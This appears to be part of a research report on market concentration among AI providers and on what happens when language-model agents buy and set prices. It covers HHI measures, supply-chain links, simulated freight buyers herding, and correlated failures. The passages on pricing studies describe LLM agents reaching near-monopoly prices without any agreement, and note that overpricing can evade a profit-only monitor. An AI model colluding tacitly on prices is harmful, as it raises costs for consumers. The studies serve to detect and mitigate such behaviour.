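| Source | Unit | Date | Largest share | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statcounter | Clicks from chatbots to websites | April 2026 | ChatGPT, 77% | about 6,000 | 1.7 |
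| Momentic | Visits to seven chatbots | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 57% | about 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Autorité de la concurrence | Probably users | May 2026 | not given | at least 2,352 | at most 4.3 |
| Du | Proxies for sales of model services | Early 2026 | OpenAI, 34% | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Akimitsu | Usage on OpenRouter | July 2026 | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |

(The first three HHIs follow from the published shares. Du and Akimitsu calculated the other two.)

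The HHI of 1,149 for OpenRouter may be right for the usage it handles, but it is probably too low for the rest of the market. Akimitsu argues from this figure that public debate has focused on the least concentrated part of the AI industry. However, OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI usage, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), and its customers are unusual. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) explains that they are mostly application developers who want to be able to switch models, which they can do by changing one line of text. OpenRouter's usage excludes large companies with negotiated contracts and the providers' own products, including ChatGPT.

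### Tokens, dollars and downloads

Even on OpenRouter, the result depends on the unit. Most OpenRouter figures count tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write and that providers charge for. A token from one provider can cost ten times as much as a token from another. Codesota's *OpenRouter trends* (2026), from a small tracking site, estimated providers' shares of spending for four weeks in March and April 2026 by multiplying each one's tokens by its average current price:

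| Provider | Share of tokens | Share of dollars | Added to HHI, tokens | Added to HHI, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3% | 7.0% | 177 | 49 |
| Xiaomi | 13.0% | 9.0% | 169 | 81 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 12.7% | 4.6% | 161 | 21 |
| Anthropic | 12.3% | 46.3% | 151 | 2,144 |

The four providers look almost equal when measured in tokens. In dollars, Anthropic's share alone puts the market above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The figures imply that Anthropic's tokens cost about $8 per million on average, compared with $0.77 for Qwen's.

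Dollars are the better unit for a competition authority because they show which companies' models customers will pay more for. Tokens more closely track how much work agents do with each model, which matters more for shared errors. Neither unit reflects the stakes of that work. An agent that approves a large loan may use fewer tokens than one that summarises a day's emails.

A third approach counts each released model equally, regardless of how many people use it. Akimitsu reports that, by this measure, the HHI for developers of frontier models was only about 490 in 2025. Grouping the same kind of data by country gave an HHI of 5,539 for the first part of 2026, because nearly all the developers were American or Chinese. That figure is based on only 23 models.

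Researchers can also count downloads of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. They considered using OpenRouter data but found its range of models and users too limited. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads. Concentration then fell steeply as volunteers and small groups published their own versions of image generators. It rose again in 2025, when DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads.

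Downloads are a rough guide to use, because one copy may answer millions of requests while another is never run. Some downloads come from automated software that repeatedly fetches old models, so Longpre and colleagues counted a download only if the model was less than a year old.

Measuring market share also requires deciding whether to credit a modified model to its publisher or to the developer that trained the original. Among models from the latest year, the most downloaded publisher was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of downloads. It mainly repackages other developers' models to run on ordinary computers, so crediting the publisher makes it look like a major developer. The same choice arises when measuring the market for agents.

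### Concentration behind the brand names

Suppose ten companies of equal size each sell an agent that checks invoices. Six of the agents use a model from one provider, three use a model from a second, and one uses a model from a third. The first two providers rent computers from the same cloud company, and the market's only two cloud companies use chips from the same company.

| Level | Shares | HHI |
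|---|---|---|
| Agents | ten sellers with 10% each | 1,000 |
| Foundation models | 60%, 30%, 10% | 4,600 |
| Clouds | 90%, 10% | 8,200 |
| Chips | 100% | 10,000 |

A buyer who looked only at the brands would see a competitive market. Unless sellers disclose which models they use, an outsider can't easily calculate the second line, and similar answers, like those of the two models from Google and Writer, are only a clue.

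Actual products have the same layers. Microsoft's Copilot at first relied heavily on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft has since combined them with its own and others', according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a non-profit research centre. A Copilot user may therefore be relying on OpenAI for one request and on Microsoft for the next. The French authority says it has become fairly easy to start selling agents. That is largely because newcomers can build on someone else's model, so a hundred new agents may add very little variety among the underlying models.

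*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) is the most ambitious attempt to trace these links. The researchers started with 36 model developers, searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about each one, and used a language model to extract every business relationship. After cleaning, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links from November 2022 to October 2026. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand and could fully confirm 45. Of the other five, four had sources that were no longer available and one had a wrong detail.

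The map includes several dependencies that aren't apparent from brand names. IBM rents larger models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need them, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has used OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. Scale AI has prepared training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so competing models may have learned from the same contractor's work.

The companies with the largest market shares are also tied to one another. Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months of the data, and Google and Anthropic in 44. The links include investment, supply and partnership. If Google and Anthropic counted as one firm, the HHI for chatbot visits in October would be about 580 points higher. Counting them that way would overstate concentration, since an investor doesn't necessarily control a company, but ignoring their ties would understate it.

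Cen and colleagues also calculated an HHI, which is surprisingly low. On the scale used here, it is about 360 for links involving models, equivalent to 28 firms of equal size. Their HHI counts relationships, so a small trial counts as much as a contract worth billions, and they expect concentration to be higher when measured by revenue. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The effective number of firms rose over the period, which means the HHI fell. The other two measures, the share held by the top 10% of companies and an index of inequality, can rise simply because many small companies have joined the network. The map also can't include private deals, or most deals reported only in languages other than English.

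Further down the supply chain, the shares are much less equal. Akimitsu reports that three companies have 63% of the cloud market, with an HHI of 1,410. A single firm supplies about 86% of specialised AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins those chips to their memory, for an HHI of 8,100, and the Dutch company ASML makes all of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Sharing a supplier creates a different kind of dependence from sharing a model. Two agents on the same cloud will go down in the same outage, but they have no particular reason to make the same errors, such as misreading the same invoice.

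### Using several providers

Multihoming, or using several providers at once, makes market shares harder to interpret, because a customer who divides work between two providers depends less on either than a customer who uses only one. It also makes it harder for a leading provider to drive out its rivals, since customers can try a new provider without giving up the old one.

Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs* that multihoming was already common among applications on OpenRouter in early 2025. The best later figure is for accounts rather than applications. In data from January 2024 to April 2026, Borri and colleagues found that 70% of accounts had used at least two providers and that the average account had used more than five models.

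The true rate of multihoming is probably lower than 70%. That figure appears to cover an account's activity over the whole period, so a developer who left one provider for another would count the same as one who uses both. OpenRouter also exists to make switching easy. Zhang and colleagues point out that companies will switch more slowly once they have tested and approved one model for a particular job. No one seems to have counted how many applications multihome across the whole market.

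Few members of the general public use all the leading chatbots. Salience cites Similarweb figures of 494 million people who use ChatGPT, 310 million who use Gemini and 86 million who use Claude, but only 29 million who use all three, about a third of Claude's users and 6% of ChatGPT's. Salience doesn't give the number who use exactly two, which would be more informative.

An application that uses several providers can still depend on each of them. If it sends its programming tasks to Claude and its translations to Gemini, an outage at either provider would stop the tasks that provider handles. The application is protected only if its developers can quickly move tasks from one to the other and have checked that the replacement does them well enough. Even then, the replacement may make many of the same mistakes, as Kohli's judges from seven companies did.

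### Is the market tipping?

A market tips when one company's lead attracts more customers, which increases its lead until rivals can no longer catch up. This happened with search engines and social media, and competition authorities worry that it could happen with AI.

The Autorité de la concurrence is concerned that newcomers will find it harder to grow in the market than to enter it. A newcomer can rent a model or download an open-weight one, but it then has to reach users who already have Copilot in Microsoft Office, Gemini on their Android phones and Meta AI in WhatsApp. Established companies also have user data that newcomers can't get, though the authority considers data less of a barrier for specialised agents. Some also run search engines that help their agents find information. Each task also adds to the cost of running an agent. PPC Land reports an estimate from the consultancy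 EY that a complex agent task cost an average of $1.20 in 2026, compared with four cents for a single chatbot response in 2023.

Lock-in adds to these barriers. An agent becomes more useful as it learns a user's habits and builds a record of past work, and the user may lose all of this by switching. The owner of a popular service can also shut rivals out. In January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from the WhatsApp interface for businesses, which left Meta AI as the only one there. Meta later offered access for a fee, but the European Commission found that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and in June it ordered Meta to restore access while the Commission's investigation continues.

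ICLE argued against these fears in a submission to the French inquiry. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but they gain little from other people using the same chatbot, so a leading chatbot's popularity does less to attract new users. User data helps providers improve their models, but ICLE thinks this matters less as public datasets grow and developers train on synthetic data. New companies keep raising money, and many specialise, which makes it less likely that one product will dominate every market. ICLE mainly worries that regulators will act on today's market shares and discourage competition that would otherwise change them.

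The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* supports much of this for the models themselves. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best available performance at some price rose from two to eight, and their models typically kept that position for only a few months. But the OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots, so the total bill can rise while prices fall. It expects the risks to competition to grow, especially where the same company owns the cloud, the model and the product that people use.

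Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the lost share. A leading model's share takes nine weeks to halve in programming and seven months in role-play, but it does not decline in translation.

This is strong evidence that developers who can switch will switch, but it is about models, not companies. Three companies could hold the entire market between them for a decade while taking turns at having the best model, each losing most of its share within a few months and winning it back with its next release. The OECD's count of developers is better evidence of competition between companies, although a good model at a good price doesn't guarantee customers.

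Open-weight models are the most obvious threat to the market leaders. Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models, which only their owners can offer or license, took 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much on average. By July 2026 that had reversed, and Akimitsu reports that Chinese open-weight models alone had about 66% of usage. Their share of spending was probably much smaller, given that Anthropic received 46% of spending that spring. Because any company can host an open-weight model, customers can switch hosts without changing models. This makes it harder for hosts to lock customers in, but it doesn't reduce epistemic monoculture if every host runs the same model.

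Evidence that default placement helps AI apps gain users is also mixed. Apptopia's figures for phone apps show that Gemini, which comes with Android, gained 10.5 percentage points of share while ChatGPT lost 23.8. Yet Salience's US figures show that Claude, which has no comparable advantage, more than quadrupled its monthly app users in the year to May 2026. Gemini's monthly app users grew by 31% over the same period, while Microsoft 365 Copilot's fell by 31%. The Copilot figure may be misleading, because people can use Copilot inside Word without opening the app.

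On these figures, the market isn't tipping towards OpenAI, which has been losing share by nearly every measure. But a few companies could still end up controlling it. The three largest chatbots had 93% of visits in October, and two of their owners are linked by investment. Concentration looks less worrying among developers, who can switch easily, than in consumer products and office software, where switching is harder, so both sides may be right about different parts of the market.

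The French authority's six recommendations mostly concern the parts of the market where switching is hard. They come from an advisory opinion in which the authority accuses no company of breaking the law. It first asks regulators to make full use of existing laws and says any new ones should be made at EU level. It then asks them to watch for large companies investing in rival agent developers, defaults that are hard to change, and unfair ranking of the services that agents suggest. To examine the ranking issue, it asked ChatGPT and Gemini shopping questions.

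The authority's third recommendation is that the European Commission consider bringing the cloud marketplaces where businesses choose models under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. ICLE points out that the Act already covers AI features inside those platforms but may not cover a standalone product such as ChatGPT, however large it becomes. It also warns that extending the Act to AI services could discourage experiments with new products.

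The remaining recommendations are to help users compare agents, let them switch agents without losing their data, and keep any one company from controlling the technical standards for online shopping by agents. Being able to switch this way would also help settle part of the argument about tipping. If users could bring their histories to a new agent and still stayed with the market leader, lock-in would be a weaker explanation for its position.

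## What happens to a market when agents do the buying and pricing?

When agents do the buying, market concentration can also build up among sellers, because agents with the same preferences may buy mostly from a few sellers, even if the agents come from competing providers. When agents set prices, they can keep prices high without any agreement between the firms using the agents. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because there is little public data on agents that buy goods or set prices for real firms.

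### Fifty buyers and twenty carriers

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a market for road freight. Every day for thirty days, fifty buying agents each had one load to send and twenty trucking companies, or carriers, to choose from. The agents ran on small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and in most runs all fifty used the same model. Ten agents had instructions to put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten specialist experience, while the last ten weighed everything evenly.

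Each agent read a list of carriers with their prices, customer ratings, sizes and specialties, and named three in order of preference. The load went to the first choice if that carrier had room, and otherwise to the second or third. If all three were full, the load didn't move and the buyer bore a delay cost. Each carrier then adjusted its price, between a floor and a ceiling:

new price = old price × (1 + 0.1 × (tons requested ÷ daily capacity − 1))

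For example, a carrier with room for 50 tons that received requests for 150 would raise its price by 20%.

On the first day the agents had no history and couldn't see one another's choices, but they still converged on a few carriers. The most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices, depending on the run, and the top three received 62% to 96%. Each run had a new set of carriers and a new favourite. When Ezaki and colleagues kept the carriers the same and changed the model, GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all favoured the same carrier, which received up to 38 of the 50 requests (76%). No carrier could take more than 70 tons a day, or about four loads of the average 16 tons.

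The agents weren't necessarily wrong. Their favourite in that market was the cheapest of the highly reliable established carriers, and human buyers might have liked it too. The simulation had no human buyers for comparison, although *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's. Ezaki and colleagues describe the first-day result as an upper bound, because all fifty agents had the same prompt apart from their stated priority. Real firms would write their own instructions and have their own contracts.

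### Capacity limits and rising prices

Ezaki and colleagues measured concentration as the top three carriers' share of first choices, giving recent days more weight. With GPT agents, this share fell from 79% on the first day to 42% by the end of the month. They put that at roughly 2.4 times the 18% that the top three would get if agents chose at random.

In one run, the favourite's price reached the ceiling within 13 days and its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Agents turned to cheap carriers with few or no reviews. One carrier started with a rating of 0.25 from four reviews, although its true reliability was 0.90. It carried 81 loads during the month and finished with a rating of 0.84. The crowding at the favourite gave newcomers a chance to build a reputation, whereas in human markets they often can't get the work they need to do so.

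When prices changed at a half or a fifth of the normal rate, the favourite lost business more slowly but still finished with 15% to 17% of first choices, about the same as at the normal rate. So capacity limits were the main reason business spread away from the favourite, and prices mainly affected how fast this happened. This correction raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved the buyers' net benefit per load.

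Ezaki and colleagues conclude that one-off audits of how similarly agents choose overstate the danger, because the first day is the worst. This conclusion is reasonable for freight, where a full truck forces the next buyer to go elsewhere. But a company that sells software downloads can serve almost any number of customers, so no similar limit would push agents to other sellers. A first-day audit of that market might be close to the long-run result.

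Even in freight, the correction was incomplete. In further runs with GPT agents, the top three carriers' final share ranged from 31% to 69%. Replacing customer ratings with each carrier's true reliability made no detectable difference to the average share or its spread. However, reliability didn't affect deliveries in this simulation, so agents lost nothing by ignoring it. The simulated carriers also never tried to win over the agents, though real carriers probably would.

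### Longer lists, other models and four interventions

Some agents saw only part of the market, as they might on a website that shows a few options at a time. With GPT agents, the top three carriers' final share stayed between 26% and 31% when each list had up to ten randomly chosen carriers. It rose to 40% with 15 carriers and 43% with all twenty. The share followed the same pattern with Gemini agents, reaching 51%, but stayed between 25% and 31% with Claude agents however long the list was.

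Short lists made agents' choices less alike by showing them different options. The favourite carrier appeared on only 15% of the three-carrier lists but on every list of twenty. When it was listed, agents chose it 57% of the time from three carriers and 14% of the time from twenty.

Ezaki and colleagues then tried four interventions with lists of all twenty carriers:

| Change to the market | Top three's final share of first choices |
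|---|---|
| None (average of ten runs) | 46% |
| Show each carrier's remaining capacity | 29% |
| Use a mix of GPT, Claude and Gemini agents | 41% |
| List the carriers in a fixed order | about 42% |
| Show how popular each carrier is | about 44% |

Showing the carriers' remaining capacity was the only change that had a clear effect. It also roughly doubled the buyers' net benefit, from 0.19 to 0.41 per unit shipped, mostly by preventing failed shipments. The display changed during the day as carriers filled up, so it gave each agent indirect information about what the others had already chosen. On the first day, the HHI of the carriers' shares of requests was about 1,100 with the display and 3,100 without it.

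The mixed group did little better than GPT alone, probably because all three models had the same first-day favourite. With only five runs, though, the simulation could have missed a modest benefit. Ezaki and colleagues advise prioritising platform design over model choice, but their results suggest that model choice matters too. Claude agents produced about as little market concentration as GPT agents that could see remaining capacity. Claude agents started with the same favourite as GPT agents, so the difference between the models presumably lies in how they reacted to prices and refusals.

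### The French shopping test

The freight agents received their options from a platform, but agents that search the web have to find their own, and they may look in different places. From 20 to 30 May 2026, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, asked ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions with web search on and logged the sites they visited. An annex to its *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026) describes the test. In 350 of the questions, a shopper wanted advice on electronics, household appliances, transport or hotels. The other 200 were follow-up requests for French shops' offers and prices on the electronics and appliances.

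ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 opening questions but cited it only twice. Gemini's most visited site was YouTube, which it consulted for 68 questions. Only YouTube and the rail-ticket seller SNCF Connect were among the ten most visited sites for both agents. The lists differed partly because ChatGPT often turned French questions into English searches.

The lists overlapped more once the questions turned to prices. Five sites appeared on both: the retailers Darty, Fnac and Boulanger, the price-comparison site Idealo and the technology site Frandroid. ChatGPT still consulted Reddit for 171 of the 200 follow-up questions, or 86%. (The authority's table gives 49% because it divides by 350.)

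These results are compatible with the freight simulation because they concern different stages of a purchase. Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents the same kind of information about the same carriers and recorded which ones they chose. The Autorité de la concurrence recorded where agents looked for information, but its results don't compare the products they recommended. ChatGPT and Gemini could read different reviews and recommend the same laptop. They could also weigh offers the same way but choose different shops because they had seen different offers, much as short lists kept the freight agents from choosing the same carriers.

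Differences between ChatGPT and Gemini don't guarantee variety among either one's users. Gemini consulted Idealo for 174 of the 200 follow-up questions, so a change to Idealo's rankings could affect a large share of Gemini's shoppers. The range of sites ChatGPT cited also depended on the product. It cited only 42 different sites for 100 transport questions, but 152 for 50 hotel questions.

The authority says its results aren't statistically significant and can't count as findings. It accessed both agents through developer interfaces, and they may behave differently in their apps and on their websites. It also expects the method to become outdated when agents can read shops' catalogues directly instead of searching the web. If competing agents all read the same catalogues, their shopping could become more like the freight simulation.

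Agents that complete purchases weren't yet available in France when the authority published its opinion. Less than 5% of the traffic to shopping sites there came through AI agents, although the authority says this share could reach nearly 25% by 2030.

### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can sometimes keep prices high without communicating, which economists call tacit collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows how in a simulated market with four sellers, who each pay 1.00 to supply one unit. If each seller sets its most profitable price given what the others charge, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per round. If they priced like a single monopoly, each would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20.

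A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34 in that round. If the others then drop to 1.33 and it has to follow, it earns 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08, or 0.50, over three rounds, compared with 0.60 if it had stayed at 2.05. A seller that expects this response and cares about future profit therefore has a reason not to cut.

In a study first released in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested whether language models would price this way. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), they described it as the first experiment on autonomous collusion by such agents. Lee reports that two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds. They were told to maximise long-run profit, but they could not communicate and their instructions did not mention coordination. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In their written plans,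 they often expressed concern about price wars, and small changes to the prompt's wording affected how high prices went.

Lee extended this to markets with four sellers and different models, using the cheapest model from each of four providers. Each combination played 20 times for 200 rounds. The collusion index compares the sellers' average profit with the two benchmarks:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

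| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 1 |
| Four Claude agents | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini agents | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT agents | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT agents usually charged more than a monopoly would and drove customers away, which made their index negative. A monitor that tracked only profit would miss the overpricing and could mistake the negative index for fierce competition.

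Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sellers did better with Gemini and Claude together than with either alone, but prices were close to competitive when the market had one agent from each of the four models. Lee tested seven mixtures, so the evidence for any one of them is weak, though it is strongest for the four-model mixture.

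The threat of a price war doesn't fully explain these high prices. After the first 30 rounds, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent cut its own price in the next round only 22% of the time. Claude agents did so 18% of the time. The agents' opening prices seem to have mattered a great deal. Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and Claude agents opened at exactly 2.50 in all 220 of theirs. Their prices then fell for a while and mostly stopped moving. Firms that independently bought the same model would therefore start at the same price.

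The seller that keeps prices high may not earn the most. When two Gemini agents competed with two DeepSeek agents, the DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less and earned more. An investigator who looked for the most profitable seller would find DeepSeek, although Gemini's high opening price did more to raise market prices.

### Which differences bring prices down?

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one difference between sellers at a time. Their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1, an open model. Two agents with a long-term goal charged 22% more than the competitive price.

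| Difference between the two sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| None, both with a long-term goal | 22% |
| One has a larger model than the other | 21% |
| One cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One has less data on past prices | 7% |
| One uses an older type of learning algorithm | 2% to 8% |

The number of sellers also affected prices, though not linearly. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% above it with four and 3% above it with five.

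How a firm sets up its agent can matter as much as which model it buys. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets in which customers always buy from the cheapest seller, which should push prices down almost to cost. Agents kept prices high when they saw the full record of their rivals' prices and set a new price every round. When agents instead saw summaries of past results and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditing the model and its prompt isn't enough.

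As in the freight simulation, what agents see seems to affect the market more reliably than simply mixing providers does. Some evidence also comes from real markets, although it concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

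The French authority regards collusion between AI agents as a possible future risk. It says agents can't yet negotiate or act for buyers independently enough to make collusion likely, but that the risk would grow if agents set prices and only a few different agents were in use.

### Pricing models that make the same mistakes

Shared errors can raise prices even if sellers never react to one another. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025) analyses two firms that use algorithms to decide which customers get a discount. Each firm offers a discount to the customers its algorithm predicts would not pay full price.

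Suppose both algorithms are right about 80% of customers. If their errors are independent, the results per 100 customers of each type would be:

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who can afford only the discounted price but get no discount from either firm | 4 | 20 |
| Customers willing to pay full price who get a discount from at least one firm | 36 | 20 |

Both types of customer do worse when the algorithms make the same errors, even though neither algorithm is less accurate. Jo, Creel and colleagues prove that, in their model, consumers are always worse off as the errors become more correlated, as long as both firms keep following their algorithms' predictions.

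Firms can gain from this correlation because it protects them from being undercut, especially when customers are sensitive to price. In one example, three quarters of customers are willing to pay full price, and a full-price sale brings three times the profit of a discounted one. When the two firms offer these customers different prices, only one in ten chooses the higher price. Under these conditions, both firms earn more with identical algorithms that are right 60% of the time than with independent ones that are right 72% of the time.

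An experiment with 2018 US census data produced a similar result. The two firms had to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000, as a stand-in for willingness to pay. They could use a simpler method or a more accurate one whose errors were less correlated between firms. Under some market conditions, both firms earned more when they both used the simpler method.

But neither firm would gain by switching to the less accurate method alone, so they would need a way to coordinate the switch. Jo, Creel and colleagues suggest that a firm could announce its choice publicly to invite its rival to follow. They also propose that choosing an algorithm because its errors match a competitor's could count as illegal collusion, even though US law generally allows firms to charge similar prices without an agreement. Proving that intention would be difficult, since firms also have good reasons to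 buy the same popular model.

### What a monitor should log

Anyone monitoring buying agents should log what the agents ask for as well as what they get. In the last week of the freight simulation, the top three carriers received 46% of first choices but 39% of all requests, because agents whose first choice was full had to try others. Completed sales would look even less concentrated, because a full carrier can't accept more work. Refused orders, delays and prices paid would show how much the crowding hurt buyers.

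Monitoring also requires a record of which options each agent saw. Without it, there is no way to tell whether agents chose the same seller because they shared preferences or because a platform showed them all the same short list. For agents that search the web, the record should include the sites they consulted, because citations alone would have made Reddit look almost irrelevant to ChatGPT's answers.

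Random choice is a simple baseline for judging how much concentration is excessive, but it treats good and bad sellers alike. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each competitor's market share with a "fair share" proportional to its quality score. The paper simulates ten users who choose among AI systems and learn from the accuracy of the answers. Qwen3's fair share, based on its test score, was 29%. It won 36% of requests when it entered the market late, but 58% in the second half of another simulation where it was available from the start. The gap suggests an early lead can matter as well as quality, although two small simulations can't establish how much.

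Like a high HHI, a share above the fair share is a reason to check whether buyers are missing good alternatives, but it doesn't prove there is a problem.

The log should also record model versions and update dates, because an update can suddenly shift sales between sellers. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) repeated a shopping experiment after Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one. The products hadn't changed, but the Fitbit Versa's market share fell by 25.1%. Without the update date, a monitor might look for the cause in the product or its price.

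For pricing agents, the log should include every price change, costs, sales and profits, and how each agent responds when a rival undercuts it. It should also record each agent's model, instructions and access to rivals' prices. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the exact competitive price, so the monitor has to estimate it from costs and demand. It could get more direct evidence by running copies of the agents in a test market and changing one thing at a time, such as hiding rivals' past prices. If prices fall in the test, the same change would be worth trying in the real market.

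## Does a concentrated market of providers make agents fail together?

A dominant provider's failures do more damage because a fault in its model can reach most agents at once. But agents from competing providers can also fail together if they follow the same selling rules or react to the same false news. Researchers have modelled this most precisely in finance, where a shared mistake shows up as a fall in prices. Their evidence on AI agents comes from experiments, simulations and mathematics. The real market crises behind their models happened long before such agents existed.

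### The losses of 1987 and 2007

Investors herd when they set aside their own judgement and follow others. Forced selling can look the same from outside, but a rule or a lender requires the sale, and the seller may have no opinion about the price.

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell by 22.6%. Carlson (2006), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, calls the crash a major systemic shock that severely impaired the working of the markets. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, which meant following a formula to sell shares or index futures (contracts on the value of the whole market) as prices fell and buy them back as prices rose. In stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the task force that investigated the crash recalls that investors were protecting $60 billion to $90 billion of shares this way.

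Suppose a fund has $100 million and never wants to have less than $80 million. Its rule is to hold shares worth three times the amount it has above $80 million, so it starts with $60 million in shares. If shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and is only $14 million above its minimum. The rule now allows $42 million in shares, but the fund still holds $54 million, so it must sell $12 million.

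That sale pushes prices down and triggers more sales. If each fall causes another half as large, an initial drop of 4% grows to 4 + 2 + 1 + ..., or 8%. In general:

total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − κ)

κ is the ratio of each fall to the one before. With κ = 0.8, the 4% drop grows to 20% in total, and with κ = 1 the selling never stops.

According to *Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, a cascade of this kind is perhaps the most widely held explanation of the 1987 crash. Portfolio insurance drove index futures below the price of the shares, and traders who profit from such gaps then sold the shares. Exchanges introduced trading halts afterwards. The New York Stock Exchange now stops trading temporarily when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% (Federal Reserve History, *Stock Market Crash of 1987*).

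The losses of August 2007 hit a narrower group. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) studied computer-driven funds that bought some shares and bet against others, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them. In the week of 6 August, several of the most successful funds reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value.

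Khandani and Lo think one or more large funds had to sell quickly to raise cash or reduce borrowing. Their sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, which then had to sell too. From 8 August, market makers, the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell, put less money at risk, which made the disruption worse. The funds' strategies recovered sharply on 10 August, as one would expect if forced sales had caused the losses. The losses and the share trades are on record, but the funds' positions are private, so Khandani and Lo inferred the cause by simulating typical strategies. They describe their explanation as speculative and tentative.

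In 1987 a shared selling rule pulled down the whole market, and in 2007 similar holdings hurt a particular group of funds. Neither explanation requires a dominant supplier. Several competing firms sold portfolio insurance in 1987, so an investor who switched firms would still have been selling during the same price falls.

### A simulated market of AI advisers

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated a market in which 3,000 AI agents manage clients' money. Each agent divides a portfolio between cash and the shares of 20 large US companies. Price movements combine real data from 1990 to 2022, rearranged in blocks, with the effect of the agents' own trading. The agents follow fixed rules rather than running on language models, and Kohli chose how similar their opinions would be.

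An agent shifts money towards the shares it expects to do well. It may also follow an automatic risk rule, which it checks every day. Half of the agents reduce their holdings when prices become more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings when a client's portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak. Clients consult their agents more often after large price movements, which leads to more trading at those times.

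### The limit on independent advisers

Kohli derived a formula that links the concentration of providers to the effective number of independent advisers. It divides the variation in agents' opinions into parts. A share *h* is specific to the client, and the rest, 1 − h, comes from the foundation model. Of the model's part, a share ρ is common to all providers and 1 − ρ is particular to one provider. (In earlier sections, ρ stood for the average correlation itself.) The derivation takes five steps:

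1. Two agents with the same provider share the model's whole contribution, so their opinions have a correlation of 1 − h.
2. Two agents with different providers share only what all models have in common, so their correlation is (1 − h)ρ.
3. If there are many agents, the chance that two of them have the same provider is H, the HHI as a fraction.
4. The average correlation is therefore H(1 − h) + (1 − H)(1 − h)ρ, which simplifies to (1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H).
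5. The effective number of agents can't exceed 1 divided by the average correlation.

This gives:

limit on independent advisers = 1 ÷ [(1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Kohli uses ρ = 0.48 and h = 0.4. For consumer chatbots, H is 0.66, so the average correlation is 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66), or 0.49. The limit is therefore 2.0, which means the agents' opinions carry no more information than those of two independent advisers, no matter how many clients the agents serve.

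| Market | H | Average correlation | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single provider | 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 |
| Consumer chatbots | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Models sold to businesses | 0.28 | 0.38 | 2.7 |
| Perfect provider diversity | 0 | 0.29 | 3.5 |

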